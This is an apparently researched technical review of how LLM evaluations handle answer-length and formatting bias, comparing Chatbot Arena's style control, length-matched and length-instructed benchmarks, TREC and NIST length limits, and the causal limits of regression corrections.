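### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena introduced its own correction in August 2024, citing the work on AlpacaEval as a precedent. LMSYS called it style control. For each of its four features (length in tokens, headers, bold text and lists), LMSYS starts from the relative difference between the two answers:

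difference = (feature in A − feature in B) / (feature in A + feature in B)

In LMSYS's formula, answers of 520 and 500 tokens have a relative difference of about 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens have a relative difference of 0.33. In AlpacaEval's formula, both 20-token gaps count the same. LMSYS's version is closer to how readers perceive length, since few people would notice 20 extra tokens in a long answer.

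After normalizing these differences, LMSYS adds them to the Bradley-Terry model that turns votes into ratings:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here β_A and β_B are the models' strengths, z₁ to z₄ are the normalized differences in the four features, and γ₁ to γ₄ are the effects of those differences. LMSYS estimates the strengths and effects together from the votes, then ranks the models by β, which compares them as if their answers had the same style. It uses one length effect for all models, whereas AlpacaEval estimates a separate one for each.

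| Correction | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If the normalization gives each feature a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, a coefficient of 0.249 means that when two models are equally strong, the answer that is one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of votes. The effect of lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 once LMSYS also accounted for length. Answers with lists are often longer, so much of the apparent preference for lists was probably a preference for length or for the extra content in longer answers.

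LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant style factor. The changes in rank give a more complicated picture.

| Model | Original rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 10 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

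Correcting for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus up two places, while correcting for formatting alone moved it up eight. A coefficient describes the effect of a given difference in style, but a model's change in rank also depends on how much its style differs from its rivals'. Ranks also change easily when scores are close. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini were tied for sixth place before the correction.

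Gemini 1.5 Pro rose two places when LMSYS corrected for length, fell three when it corrected for formatting, and kept its original rank when LMSYS corrected for both. Anyone who saw only the original rank and the rank after both corrections would conclude that style made no difference to this model. The choice of which features to correct for therefore affects the result as much as the decision to correct at all.

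Style also affected rankings on difficult questions. In Arena's category for hard prompts, GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth place to eleventh after the full correction, while Claude 3 Opus rose from fourteenth to seventh. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first.

LMSYS warned that its analysis was observational and that length and quality could rise together because of factors the regression did not include. It gave the example of a mathematics problem, where explaining the reasoning step by step makes an answer longer and may make it more accurate. The regression's estimate of the effect of length could then include votes that the model had won through better reasoning. LMSYS planned randomized trials to measure the effect of length and formatting directly.

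### A tie rule and a correction for reward models

WildBench, a 2024 benchmark of difficult requests from real users, corrects individual judgments for length instead of the final ranking. Its judge rates one answer as much better or slightly better than the other, or declares a tie. If the slightly better answer is longer by more than a set number of characters, WildBench counts the comparison as a tie.

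Suppose model A narrowly wins 30 comparisons with much longer answers, and model B narrowly wins 20 with shorter ones. The rule turns A's 30 narrow wins into ties and leaves B's 20 unchanged. The rule needs no regression, and a developer can check by hand how it affected any comparison.

The rule is also crude. A difference of one character can decide whether a narrow win counts, and the organisers have to choose the threshold, much as NIST had to choose the weight of its brevity bonus. The rule never changes a clear win, so if padding makes the judge rate an answer much better, that answer keeps its win. But a long answer that is slightly better because it contains one more useful fact loses its win.

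Evaluators can also correct the scores of reward models, which rate each answer separately. A method called post hoc reward calibration does this without retraining the reward model. It fits a smooth curve to the rewards of many answers to estimate the average reward at each length, and then subtracts that average:

adjusted reward = reward − average reward at that length

For example, suppose a 300-word answer has a reward of 2.1 and a 150-word answer has 1.8. If the average rewards at those lengths are 1.7 and 1.1, the adjusted rewards are 0.4 and 0.7, and the shorter answer now ranks higher. The curve can also fall with length. If a reward model penalizes long answers, as several of the newer ones tested by Fein and colleagues did, the same calculation would raise the scores of long answers relative to short ones.

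This flexibility is useful now that the direction of the bias varies between models. But like the length penalty in RoSE, the method treats any difference in average reward between short and long answers as bias, even if the longer answers are better.

### Leaderboards in late 2026

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has ranked text models with style control by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), which applies the same method to its own human votes. *RSI Arena* estimated the effect of length separately for two stages of voting and obtained 0.169 (95% interval −0.036 to 0.370) and 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559). Both intervals are wide and include Arena's 2024 estimate of 0.249, but the first also includes zero. The length effect that style control is meant to remove can therefore be hard to measure in a small arena.

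Arena has much more data. LMArena (2025), as the organisation was then called, released 140,000 conversations collected between April and July 2025 and described its style coefficients as "fairly stable" over time. LMArena's earlier *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended style control to emoji count and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive, to test whether a friendlier tone could influence votes.

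In August 2025 Arena stopped applying the correction to its leaderboard for models that search the web. It had found that style had different effects there, and it returned to ordinary Bradley-Terry ratings while it studied them. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists no reversal up to 26 October 2026. Search answers contain citations and text drawn from web pages, so extra length may mean something different to voters there than in an ordinary chat.

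Arena's leaderboard dataset contains rankings with and without style control for text, vision, search and document tasks, but only one version for web development and for generating or editing images and video. Developers can compare the two text rankings to check whether a model's position depends on style control.

The same kind of regression now corrects for biases unrelated to style. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two models. It found that voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. In May it added a term for each effect to the regressions for four of its leaderboards. An answer's position is unrelated to its quality, so correcting for it is less controversial than correcting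 for length, which may reflect useful content.

Arena has also begun to rank models on evidence other than votes. Its Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, uses signals from longer tasks, such as whether users download the files a model produces, how often they retry a request and how well the model follows corrections. Users do not choose directly between a long answer and a short one, but length could still affect these signals, and the correction designed for pairwise votes does not directly apply to them.

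Other leaderboards have adopted similar controls. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, from September 2025, describes a ranking based on users' choices that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. The effects of length and loading time may be hard to separate, because longer answers usually take longer to generate. If users like detail but dislike waiting, a correction for length alone would mix the two effects.

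*What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French platform Compar:IA, recommends publishing the raw and adjusted rankings together. Mistral Large and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which use a lot of formatting, fell after adjustment, but the study argues that this does not prove their original ranks were too high. The adjustment may have removed credit for the completeness of answers as well as their appearance. Organisers should therefore describe it as a choice about what to reward, not as a way of recovering the one correct ranking.

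The study also recommends experiments in which an arena shows voters the same content with different formatting, so that any difference in votes would come from the formatting. Length is harder to test this way because, unlike adding or removing headings, making an answer much longer or shorter means changing its wording.

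## Fixed-length and length-matched tests of aligned models, 2024–2026

The corrections on AlpacaEval and Arena estimate how a comparison would have gone if both answers had been equally long. Other researchers have tried to get answers of similar length before anyone judges them, either by putting a limit in the prompt or by choosing a reference answer that matches in length. A limit in the prompt resembles DUC's fixed word limit. DUC's participants could program their systems to stop at 100 words, but a chat model has to follow the limit as an instruction, which many models did badly in 2024.

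### A limit in the prompt

Many requests do not imply a particular length. A question about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences or several pages, depending on whether the user is listening to a voice assistant or reading on a laptop. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), researchers at Meta and New York University argued that this ambiguity makes evaluation difficult, and that evaluators should remove it by stating a limit. They added limits to two existing benchmarks to create AlpacaEval-LI and MT-Bench-LI, where LI stands for "length-instructed".

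1. Three strong models (GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large) answer each instruction without a limit.
2. The length of the shortest answer becomes the limit for that instruction, and the answer itself becomes the baseline.
3. The evaluated model receives the same instruction, preceded by a request to use at most that many words.
4. An answer that exceeds the limit loses automatically.
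5. If the answer is within the limit, GPT-4 compares it with the baseline. The judge sees the original instruction but not the limit.

For example, if the three models explain how to improve one's handwriting in 310, 240 and 205 words (invented lengths), the limit is 205 words. The researchers left out three of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions because these already contained a length limit. For MT-Bench-LI, they combined each of 80 opening questions with three limits, giving 240 prompts.

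The baseline mixes answers from the three models. In the ordinary test, 91.1% of GPT-4 Turbo's answers exceeded the limit, compared with 57.8% of Claude's and 49.7% of Mistral's. An answer from one of these models stays within the limit only if it is the shortest of the three or tied for shortest, so about half the baseline answers must have come from Mistral, about 42% from Claude and only 9% from GPT-4 Turbo.

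The baseline in this design is exactly as long as the limit, so a model that stays within the limit cannot win by writing more than the baseline. But a judge that prefers longer answers can still favour the baseline over a shorter answer. A model allowed 205 words therefore has a reason to use nearly all of them, much as systems did under DUC's fixed-space rule.

### How the score mixes obedience with quality

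A model's win rate on AlpacaEval-LI depends on how often it obeys the limit and on how good its answers are when it does. Since every violation counts as a loss, the relationship is exact:

win rate = (1 − violation rate) × win rate among answers within the limit

The last column of the following table is calculated from this formula. The other figures are the researchers' own.

| Model | Average words without a limit | Average words with a limit | Violation rate | Win rate | Win rate within the limit |
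|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 302 | 154 | 10.2% | 38.5% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 282 | 180 | 39.0% | 35.7% | 59% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 219 | 183 | 37.0% | 32.9% | 52% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 277 | 187 | 49.3% | 29.2% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 223 | 158 | 17.6% | 28.8% | 35% |
| Llama 3 8B | 303 | 145 | 7.0% | 22.5% | 24% |

Llama 3 70B came first because it usually stayed within the length limit. Among answers within the limit, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo won much more often than Llama. GPT-4 Turbo wrote better answers than Mistral Large but broke more of the limits, nearly half, so their overall win rates were almost the same. The last column also reflects more than quality, because GPT-4 Turbo broke limits most often when they were over 200 words, so its answers within the limit come from a different mix of instructions than Llama's.

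The limits had some effect on every model. GPT-4 Turbo cut its average answer by a third, from 277 words to 187, but still often exceeded the limit. Llama 3 8B halved the length of its answers and rarely went over, though it exceeded 20.0% of the limits on MT-Bench-LI.

The researchers also trained models to follow length limits by adding limits to the prompts in ordinary preference data. If the preferred answer was longer than the other, they sometimes set the limit between the two lengths, so that the preferred answer exceeded it and became the losing one. A version of Llama 2 70B trained on the ordinary data alone had a violation rate of 65.8% and a win rate of 4.6%. With the added examples, the violation rate fell to 7.1% and the win rate rose to 13.6%.

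By the formula above, however, the win rate among answers within the limit rose only from about 13.5% to 14.6%. Nearly all the improvement in the overall win rate came from the model keeping to the limit more often. That helps a user who needs an answer of a certain length, but a developer who saw only the overall win rate might conclude that the model had become three times as good at answering questions.

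In the same work, the researchers tested how much the length-controlled win rate on ordinary AlpacaEval changes with answer length. They asked one model, a version of Llama 3 8B trained to follow length limits, for answers of various lengths, and its length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. They concluded that developers could still manipulate the corrected score by choosing a favourable length. As with the concise and detailed prompts discussed earlier, some of this variation may be legitimate.

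### Automatic loss and truncation

DUC cut off the text beyond the limit and scored the rest, whereas AlpacaEval-LI counts any answer over the limit as a loss. If the limit is 200 words, DUC's rule would remove the last three words of a 203-word answer. Under AlpacaEval-LI's rule, that answer would lose the comparison, just as a 600-word answer would.

Automatic loss suits a form that rejects text above a certain length, since even a slightly overlong answer is useless there. A panel on a news page can still show the beginning of a long text, so truncation suits it better. Truncation also tests whether the most important information comes first, which automatic loss does not. But it fits preference judging less well than it fitted DUC's coverage measure, because an assessor who counts facts can ignore an unfinished last sentence, whereas a judge choosing between two answers may mark down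 the whole answer for it.

Automatic loss also makes the method of counting words more important. AlpacaEval-LI uses a program that splits contractions, so "I'd" counts as two words. The researchers count 12 words in "Yes, I'd be happy to help you improve your handwriting skills!", though most people would count 11. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026), an audit of how thirteen models respond to requests for an exact word count, splits the text at spaces and counts headings and any introductory remarks. A response meant to be exactly 200 words could pass under one method and fail under the other. With truncation, the same difference in counting would remove a few words at most.

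### Reference answers of matching length

Hu and colleagues avoided the problem of obedience by leaving the evaluated model's prompt unchanged. Their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, appeared in 2024, and Hu and colleagues published the final version in November 2025. It rests on a division of an answer's quality into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability is the probability that a judge finds the answer acceptable, given its correctness, consistency and tone. It does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which generally grows with length. Hu and colleagues measured it with conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the instruction.

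They tested the idea by having GPT-4 write different kinds of answers and comparing these with its ordinary ones. When they told it to be biased, illogical or toxic, while keeping the entropy about the same, the win rate fell far below 50%. Instructions to be relevant or logical raised the win rate above 50%. When they varied only the amount of detail, entropy and win rate rose together.

These experiments show that both parts matter, but they don't show that the two can simply be added together, as Hu and colleagues assume. Entropy is also a rough measure of useful information. An answer full of surprising but irrelevant remarks could have high entropy, and answers that GPT-4 had padded with broad, unrelated details had similar entropy to its ordinary answers but lost to them.

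To build AdapAlpaca, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write reference answers to fit five length ranges: 0–200, 200–400, 400–600, 600–800 and 800–1,000 words. The evaluated model answers without a length limit, and the judge compares its answer with the reference from the same range. For example, a 270-word answer is compared with the reference from the 200–400 range.

Hu and colleagues also collected human judgments of three kinds of GPT-4 answer: concise answers, detailed answers, and answers from a "quality enhancement" prompt that asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers. The table gives win rates against the ordinary AlpacaEval baseline and against references of similar length.

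| Kind of answer | Ordinary baseline: people | Ordinary baseline: GPT-4 | Ordinary baseline: length-controlled | Similar length: people | Similar length: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Quality enhancement | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

With references of similar length, GPT-4's judgments came within about one percentage point of human preferences. The length-controlled win rate differed from human preferences by 7 to 24 points. Hu and colleagues took this as evidence that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable.

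That comparison is not a fair test of the correction, because the length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model would win at equal length, while Hu and colleagues compared it with human judgments of answers that differed in length. If the correction works, its estimates should differ from those judgments. The human win rates at similar length are a better standard, and the length-controlled win rates differ from them by much less (5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points). The regression still did worse than direct matching, especially on the "quality enhancement" answers, but the evidence comes from a single model with three prompts.

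The matching is also approximate. A 40-word answer and a 190-word reference both fall in the lowest range, so the concise answers may still have been shorter than their references. This could explain part of their low win rate of about 29%.

### How much of the gain from preference training remained

Hu and colleagues then used AdapAlpaca to compare Tülu 2, an open family of models, before and after direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO had lengthened answers in the experiments by Singhal and colleagues described above.

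| Model size | Average words, before and after | AlpacaEval win rate, before and after | AdapAlpaca win rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 204, 283 | 3.6%, 8.3% | 5.8%, 9.0% |
| 13B | 193, 277 | 4.4%, 10.8% | 8.1%, 13.2% |
| 70B | 184, 267 | 7.3%, 15.7% | 10.9%, 17.9% |

DPO still improved all three models when answers were of similar length, so longer answers did not account for all of its benefit. But the gains were smaller on AdapAlpaca, where the 7B model gained 3.2 points, compared with 4.7 on AlpacaEval, and the 70B model gained 7.0, compared with 8.3. The difference is larger in relative terms, as DPO more than doubled the win rates on AlpacaEval but raised them by only 55% to 64% on AdapAlpaca.

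Every model also scored higher on AdapAlpaca, both before and after DPO. The ordinary baseline answers averaged 363 words, far more than any of these models wrote. Hu and colleagues concluded that this length had given GPT-4 an unfair advantage.

AdapAlpaca has its own weakness in ranking models. A model that writes 150 words and one that writes 700 are compared with different references, so their win rates are comparable only if GPT-4 writes equally good answers in both length ranges. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes quality can be preserved across lengths. If GPT-4 wrote worse answers when it had to fill 700 words, a model that writes long answers would be compared with weaker references. The same problem affects the comparison before and after DPO, because training moved many answers into a longer length range. AlpacaEval-LI avoids it by giving every model the same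 limit and the same baseline for each instruction.

### How well models obey length limits

If models often break limits, a fixed budget partly measures obedience, as AlpacaEval-LI did. The violation rates from 2024 describe models that are now outdated. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBENCH*, tested 26 newer ones over a much wider range of lengths. They combined 360 tasks in English and Chinese with ten lengths from 16 to 8,192 words (characters in Chinese) and three types of instruction: "equal to", "at most" and "at least". This gave 10,800 prompts. They measured how far each answer missed the requested length:

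deviation = (actual length − requested length) / requested length

For the "equal to" instructions, they converted the deviation d into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × e^(5d) if d < 0; otherwise 100 × e^(−2d)

An answer 10% too long scores 82, and one 10% too short scores 61. Zhang and colleagues penalized excess less because a user can delete extra text. The other instructions had their own, similar scoring rules. The table shows the average scores of five models.

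| Model | Equal to | At most | At least |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 75.4 | 99.5 | 97.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 61.3 | 96.5 | 93.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0 | 96.1 | 95.5 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 97.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.1 | 82.3 | 71.8 |

Of the 26 models, 23 scored below 60 at hitting an exact length, but 19 scored above 90 at staying within an upper limit. A fixed budget needs only an upper limit, so for that purpose these results are more encouraging than the paper's overall conclusion that models are unreliable at following length instructions. However, the averages include limits of 4,096 and 8,192 words, which a model may meet only because it cannot write that much. GPT-4o's score of 97 therefore does not mean that it broke only 3% of limits, and the score is weak evidence of how well it keeps to limits of 100 or 200 words.

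Models miss length targets partly because they misjudge the length of their own answers. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to add a word count to each answer, the models tended to exceed short targets and report too few words, and to fall short of long targets and report too many. GLM-4-9B reported the requested number regardless of the actual length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning sometimes drafted an answer, counted the words and revised it, which helped with short targets but not with long ones.

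Summarization, the task for which DUC set its limits, was the hardest of the four task types for 19 of the 26 models. The summarization inputs were 10,000 to 15,000 words long, and in a separate test most models followed length instructions less well as the input grew. Benchmarks that use short questions may therefore overestimate how well a model keeps to a limit when summarizing long documents.

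*BeLLMan* (2025) tested models of several sizes on summarizing 100 research papers in 100 to 1,000 words. Within each family, the larger models generally came closer to the target, and GPT-4o came closest overall. Adding the word "exactly" to the request made Gemma 3 27B noticeably more accurate. Small changes in wording can therefore affect the results of a test that uses a single prompt, such as AlpacaEval-LI.

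Small open models still had trouble keeping to a requested length in *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026), which compared image critiques written by people and by seven models. The human critiques averaged 54 words. Without a stated range, the models wrote three to seven times as much. When asked for 30 to 60 words, individual models averaged between 48 and 118.

The study also shows that a technical cap can hide how far models exceed the requested length. The software stopped each answer at 200 tokens, which cut off 21%, 38% and 92% of the critiques from three models mid-sentence. Their recorded lengths therefore understate how much they would have written. Evaluators who truncate answers should also report lengths before the cut, because otherwise a model that far exceeds the requested length may appear to have nearly met it.

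By late 2026, short upper limits appeared to be much less of a problem. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) asked eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, about 28 topics and measured which arguments their answers covered. With limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200 words, most models' average lengths stayed close to the limit. The main exception was Grok 4, which used 72% of the allowance at 50 words and 54% at 200.

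With a limit of 1,000 words, average answer length ranged from 280 words for Grok 4 to 881 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. An upper limit equalizes length only if it is low enough that every model writes up to it. When the researchers grouped the answers by actual length, the models within each group covered nearly the same share of arguments, with a standard deviation below 3% in the groups where all eight had answers. Most of the difference in coverage under the 1,000-word limit therefore seems to have come from length.

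### What happens when the limit is removed

*MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, uses a fixed length limit much like DUC's. Models write planning briefs of up to 3,000 words, the researchers truncate longer ones, and an LLM judge scores the content against a list of criteria. The researchers also ran every model without the limit, which shows how much the limit affects the results.

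| Model | With the limit | Without the limit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.485 | 0.562 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.370 | 0.493 |

Without the length limit, GPT-6 Astra gained 0.078 (95% interval 0.024 to 0.125) by writing three times as much, and GPT-5.4 gained 0.123. These gains are large, given that the best and worst models were 0.27 apart with the limit. GPT-5.4 without the limit scored slightly higher than GPT-6 Astra with it, so comparing scores across the two conditions would reverse the models' order, as it would have for two of the summarizers in DUC 2002.

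The models' ranking was nearly the same in each condition, however, with a rank correlation of 0.95. The limit did widen GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.4, from 0.069 to 0.115. The researchers' explanation is that models can supply more relevant content than fits into a brief, so the limited version also tests how well they select what matters most. GPT-6 Astra was apparently better at this, and the advantage mattered less when there was more space.

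### Length limits at TREC

NIST still sets length limits in its evaluations. In 2024 its TREC series added a track for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a document collection and writes an answer from what it finds. The guidelines of the TREC RAG Track (2024) limited answers to 400 words, and the TREC RAG Track (2025) kept that limit.

The 2025 requests were two or three sentences long. One asked about the influence of sport on society, including athletes' pay, inclusion and changes in equipment. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a score based on nuggets, the relevant facts that TREC had used to score answers to definition questions in 2003. Language models now draft the list of nuggets, and in some versions of the evaluation NIST's assessors edit it. The score is the share of vital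 nuggets that the answer fully supports. An answer that fully supports one of three vital nuggets and partly supports the other two scores 1/3.

Because answers are limited to 400 words, the track can use recall without the length allowance that the definition questions needed. A separate score measures how well the cited document supports each sentence. For example, an answer with one fully supported sentence, one partially supported sentence and one sentence without a citation scores (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.5. Filling the remaining space with unsupported statements would lower this score but could not lower recall.

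In 2025, RAGTIME, a TREC track for writing reports from news in several languages, set two length limits for every request, 2,000 and 10,000 characters (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*). It used two limits partly because NIST could afford to have people assess the short reports but considered this too expensive for the long ones. A language model scored the long reports using facts that the assessors had selected.

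Most submissions exceeded the limits, and the organisers truncated them before scoring, as NIST had done in DUC. Most teams' short reports averaged under 2,000 characters, so the overruns must often have affected only some of a team's reports. One team's "short" reports averaged about 10,800 characters, so truncation removed more than four-fifths of the text.

The ranking of systems also depended on the length limit. Lawrie and colleagues compared the automatic scores at both lengths and found a Kendall's τ of 0.60 for the main score, an F1 that combines factual coverage with support from sources. About one pair of systems in five therefore switched order between the two lengths. For support alone, τ was 0.85, so the limit mainly affected the ranking on coverage.

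Lawrie and colleagues caution that errors in the automatic scoring could explain the changes, since automatic and human scores for the short reports agreed about equally well (τ = 0.62). But unused space clearly mattered for at least one system, the organisers' baseline, whose reports averaged 1,319 characters under both limits. Its automatic score was 0.562 each time, which put it second among the short reports and 29th among the long ones. The submission that came first at 10,000 characters had tied for 17th at 2,000. Testing at a single limit would not have shown this difference between systems that work well in a small space and systems that can use a larger one.

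### From truncation to rejection at NIST

NIST's evaluation of generative AI brought back DUC's main task almost unchanged. According to the *GenAI T2T Generators Specification* (2024), systems had to summarize about 25 documents on a topic in no more than 250 words, with no bonus for a shorter summary. DUC's main task had the same rules in its last years, and participants in the NIST evaluation had to sign a DUC data agreement.

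However, NIST tested whether other participants' programs could tell the summaries from human-written ones, rather than scoring how much relevant content they contained. A system succeeded if those programs did no better than chance. By the third round, the test set contained 1,683 summaries, 180 of them written by people, according to workshop slides from NIST (2025).

The specification originally said that NIST would truncate summaries over the limit. On 17 September 2024, NIST deleted that sentence and announced that its submission software would reject them instead. NIST gave no reason, but a summary cut off in mid-sentence would be easy to identify as a machine's, so truncation could decide the result. Rejection before submission is more lenient than the automatic loss in AlpacaEval-LI, because a team can check its summaries with NIST's software and shorten them before submitting them.

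The follow-up has moved further from DUC. In the plan for its 2026 text challenge, NIST (2026) asks for accurate texts that are "brief" and misleading ones that readers would find believable, but sets no word limit for either. Detectors could therefore use length as a clue, and generators may be able to make a false story more convincing by writing more.

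## Should fixed budgets replace length corrections?

Fixed budgets and length corrections are both meant to stop a model from winning merely because it writes more, but they measure different things.

### What each score estimates

*Direct and Indirect Effects*, which applies information theory to causal questions, defines two of the relevant quantities. The total effect is how much an outcome would change if someone switched the treatment. The controlled direct effect is how much it would change if they switched the treatment but kept the mediator at a chosen value. For a model m, a baseline b and a length z, these are

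total effect = E[score | do(model = m)] − E[score | do(model = b)]

controlled direct effect at z = E[score | do(model = m, length = z)] − E[score | do(model = b, length = z)]

E stands for the average, and "do" means that someone sets the variable instead of just observing it.

A raw win rate measures the total effect of choosing the model over the baseline, including any effect of its length on the judge. Dubois and colleagues wanted to estimate a controlled direct effect, so the regression behind length-controlled AlpacaEval sets the length difference to zero. A fixed budget measures the total effect when both models have to obey a length limit. This total effect is close to a controlled direct effect only if both models use nearly all of the budget.

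The methods also differ in how an answer gets shorter. A person could cut a 400-word answer to 200 words by removing the end, some filler or an example, or a model could plan a 200-word answer from the start. These answers would differ in quality, and the regression does not specify which one its prediction describes. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) note in *RATE* that some ambiguity of this kind is unavoidable in causal inference. A budget reduces this ambiguity because the evaluator gives the model a limit and judges the answer it writes.

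### Adjusting for a length that the model chose

Social scientists often distort their results by controlling for something the treatment could have affected, and *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2021) warns that this happens even in experiments. Giving two models the same questions makes the comparison between the models fair, but not the comparison between long and short answers, because each model determines which questions get long answers.

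To separate direct from indirect effects, an analyst has to assume that no unmeasured variable influences both the mediator and the outcome. According to *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables*, this assumption usually fails, because nobody assigns the mediator at random.

One such variable is whether the model can answer the question. Suppose the baseline always writes 200 words and length does not affect the judge's decisions. The evaluated model can answer half the questions, writes 200 words on each and wins 60% of them. On the other half, it writes 400 words of hedged guesses and wins 30%. Its raw win rate is 45%. A regression on length alone would attribute the additional losses to the extra words and predict a win rate of 60% at equal length. But a 200-word limit would not supply the missing knowledge, so the actual win rate at equal length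 would still be about 45%.

AlpacaEval's instruction term reduces this kind of error by accounting for questions that are difficult in general, but it can't fully account for gaps in one model's knowledge. The truncation attack described earlier exploits the same link between length and failure. The error can also occur in the opposite direction if a model writes most where it knows most, because the correction then removes some of the credit for its knowledge.

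### When lengths rarely overlap

If one model usually writes longer responses than the other, there may be few or no pairs of similar length. Dubois and colleagues raised this problem for the length-balanced win rate, which becomes unstable when one of its two groups is nearly empty. A regression still produces an estimate in such cases, but it depends on the assumed shape of the length effect.

Suppose a model wins 55% of the questions where its answers are 200 words longer than the baseline's and 60% of those where they are 400 words longer, with half the questions in each group. The predictions below for equal length all use these results and leave out the instruction term.

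| Assumption about length | Predicted win rate at equal length |
|---|---|
| It has no effect | 57.5% |
| The log-odds of winning rise in a straight line | 50% |
| AlpacaEval's tanh curve, without regularization | 0.5% |

The tanh curve gives such an extreme result because it is almost flat between 200 and 400 extra words, so even a small rise in that range implies an enormous effect closer to zero. AlpacaEval's regularization would prevent a prediction of 0.5%. But since no observed pair is close to equal length, the strength of the regularization would determine where the result fell between 0.5% and 57.5%.

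A budget creates the missing comparisons by making both models write in the same length range. If one can't stay within the limit, the evaluator can see that from its violation rate.

### Two models that change places

A length correction can mislead even when lengths overlap and nothing confounds them. In an invented example, model A explains everything step by step and needs space, while model B states the essentials first and adds little afterwards. Both answer the same 1,600 questions. Each answer is either 100 or 300 words long, and its length does not depend on the question. A usually writes 300 words, and B usually writes 100.

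| Length of A's answer | Length of B's answer | Questions | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | 900 | 75% |
| 300 | 300 | 300 | 70% |
| 100 | 100 | 300 | 30% |
| 100 | 300 | 100 | 25% |

A wins 675 + 210 + 90 + 25 = 1,000 comparisons, or 62.5%. The regression uses only the difference in length, so it combines the two middle rows, where the answers are equally long and A wins half the time on average. A wins 75% when its answer is 200 words longer and 25% when it is 200 words shorter. A symmetrical length effect fits these figures exactly, so the corrected win rate is 50%. For the budgets, we assume that both models fill the space and write as well as they did when they chose that length themselves.

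| Method | A's win rate | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 62.5% | A |
| Regression at equal length | 50% | Neither |
| Budget of 100 words | 30% | B |
| Budget of 300 words | 70% | A |

The corrected figure is a valid average of two opposite results, but it describes neither of them. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that when the treatment and the mediator interact, the controlled direct effect differs at each level of the mediator, and subtracting it from the total effect has no meaningful causal interpretation. The drop from 62.5% to 50% is therefore not the part of A's advantage that came from length.

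A single budget could also mislead. An organiser would conclude that B was better after testing only at 100 words, or that A was better after testing only at 300. Testing at both lengths shows the reversal and lets a developer weight the results by intended use. If 80% of an app's answers have to fit into 100 words and the rest can have 300, A's expected win rate is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 38%.

DUC's several target lengths served a similar purpose. Rankings do not always change with length, as the planning benchmark with a 3,000-word limit showed, but an evaluator has to test more than one length to find out whether they do.

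### What votes cannot show

A budget also avoids a question that votes cannot answer, namely whether people choose longer answers because those answers are better or because they are biased towards length. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, describe a vote by annotator k as

P(k prefers answer 1) = σ(r₁ − r₂ + θₖ × (δ₁ − δ₂))

Here r is the quality of an answer, δ is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, and θₖ is the annotator's bias towards long answers. Suppose a long answer beats a short one 77% of the time, which corresponds to a sum of 1.2 inside the brackets. The long answer may be better by 1.0 with a bias of 0.2, or better by 0.2 with a bias of 1.0. Both cases predict the same votes, so collecting more votes cannot distinguish them. Ferrara and colleagues proved that votes can show how annotators' biases differ from one another but not how large their shared bias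 is.

They developed this model for training, but the proof concerns the votes themselves, so it also matters for leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena. If two answers are equally long, δ₁ − δ₂ is zero and the annotator's bias drops out of the formula. This is the best argument for a fixed budget, though it depends on the models writing answers of nearly the same length.

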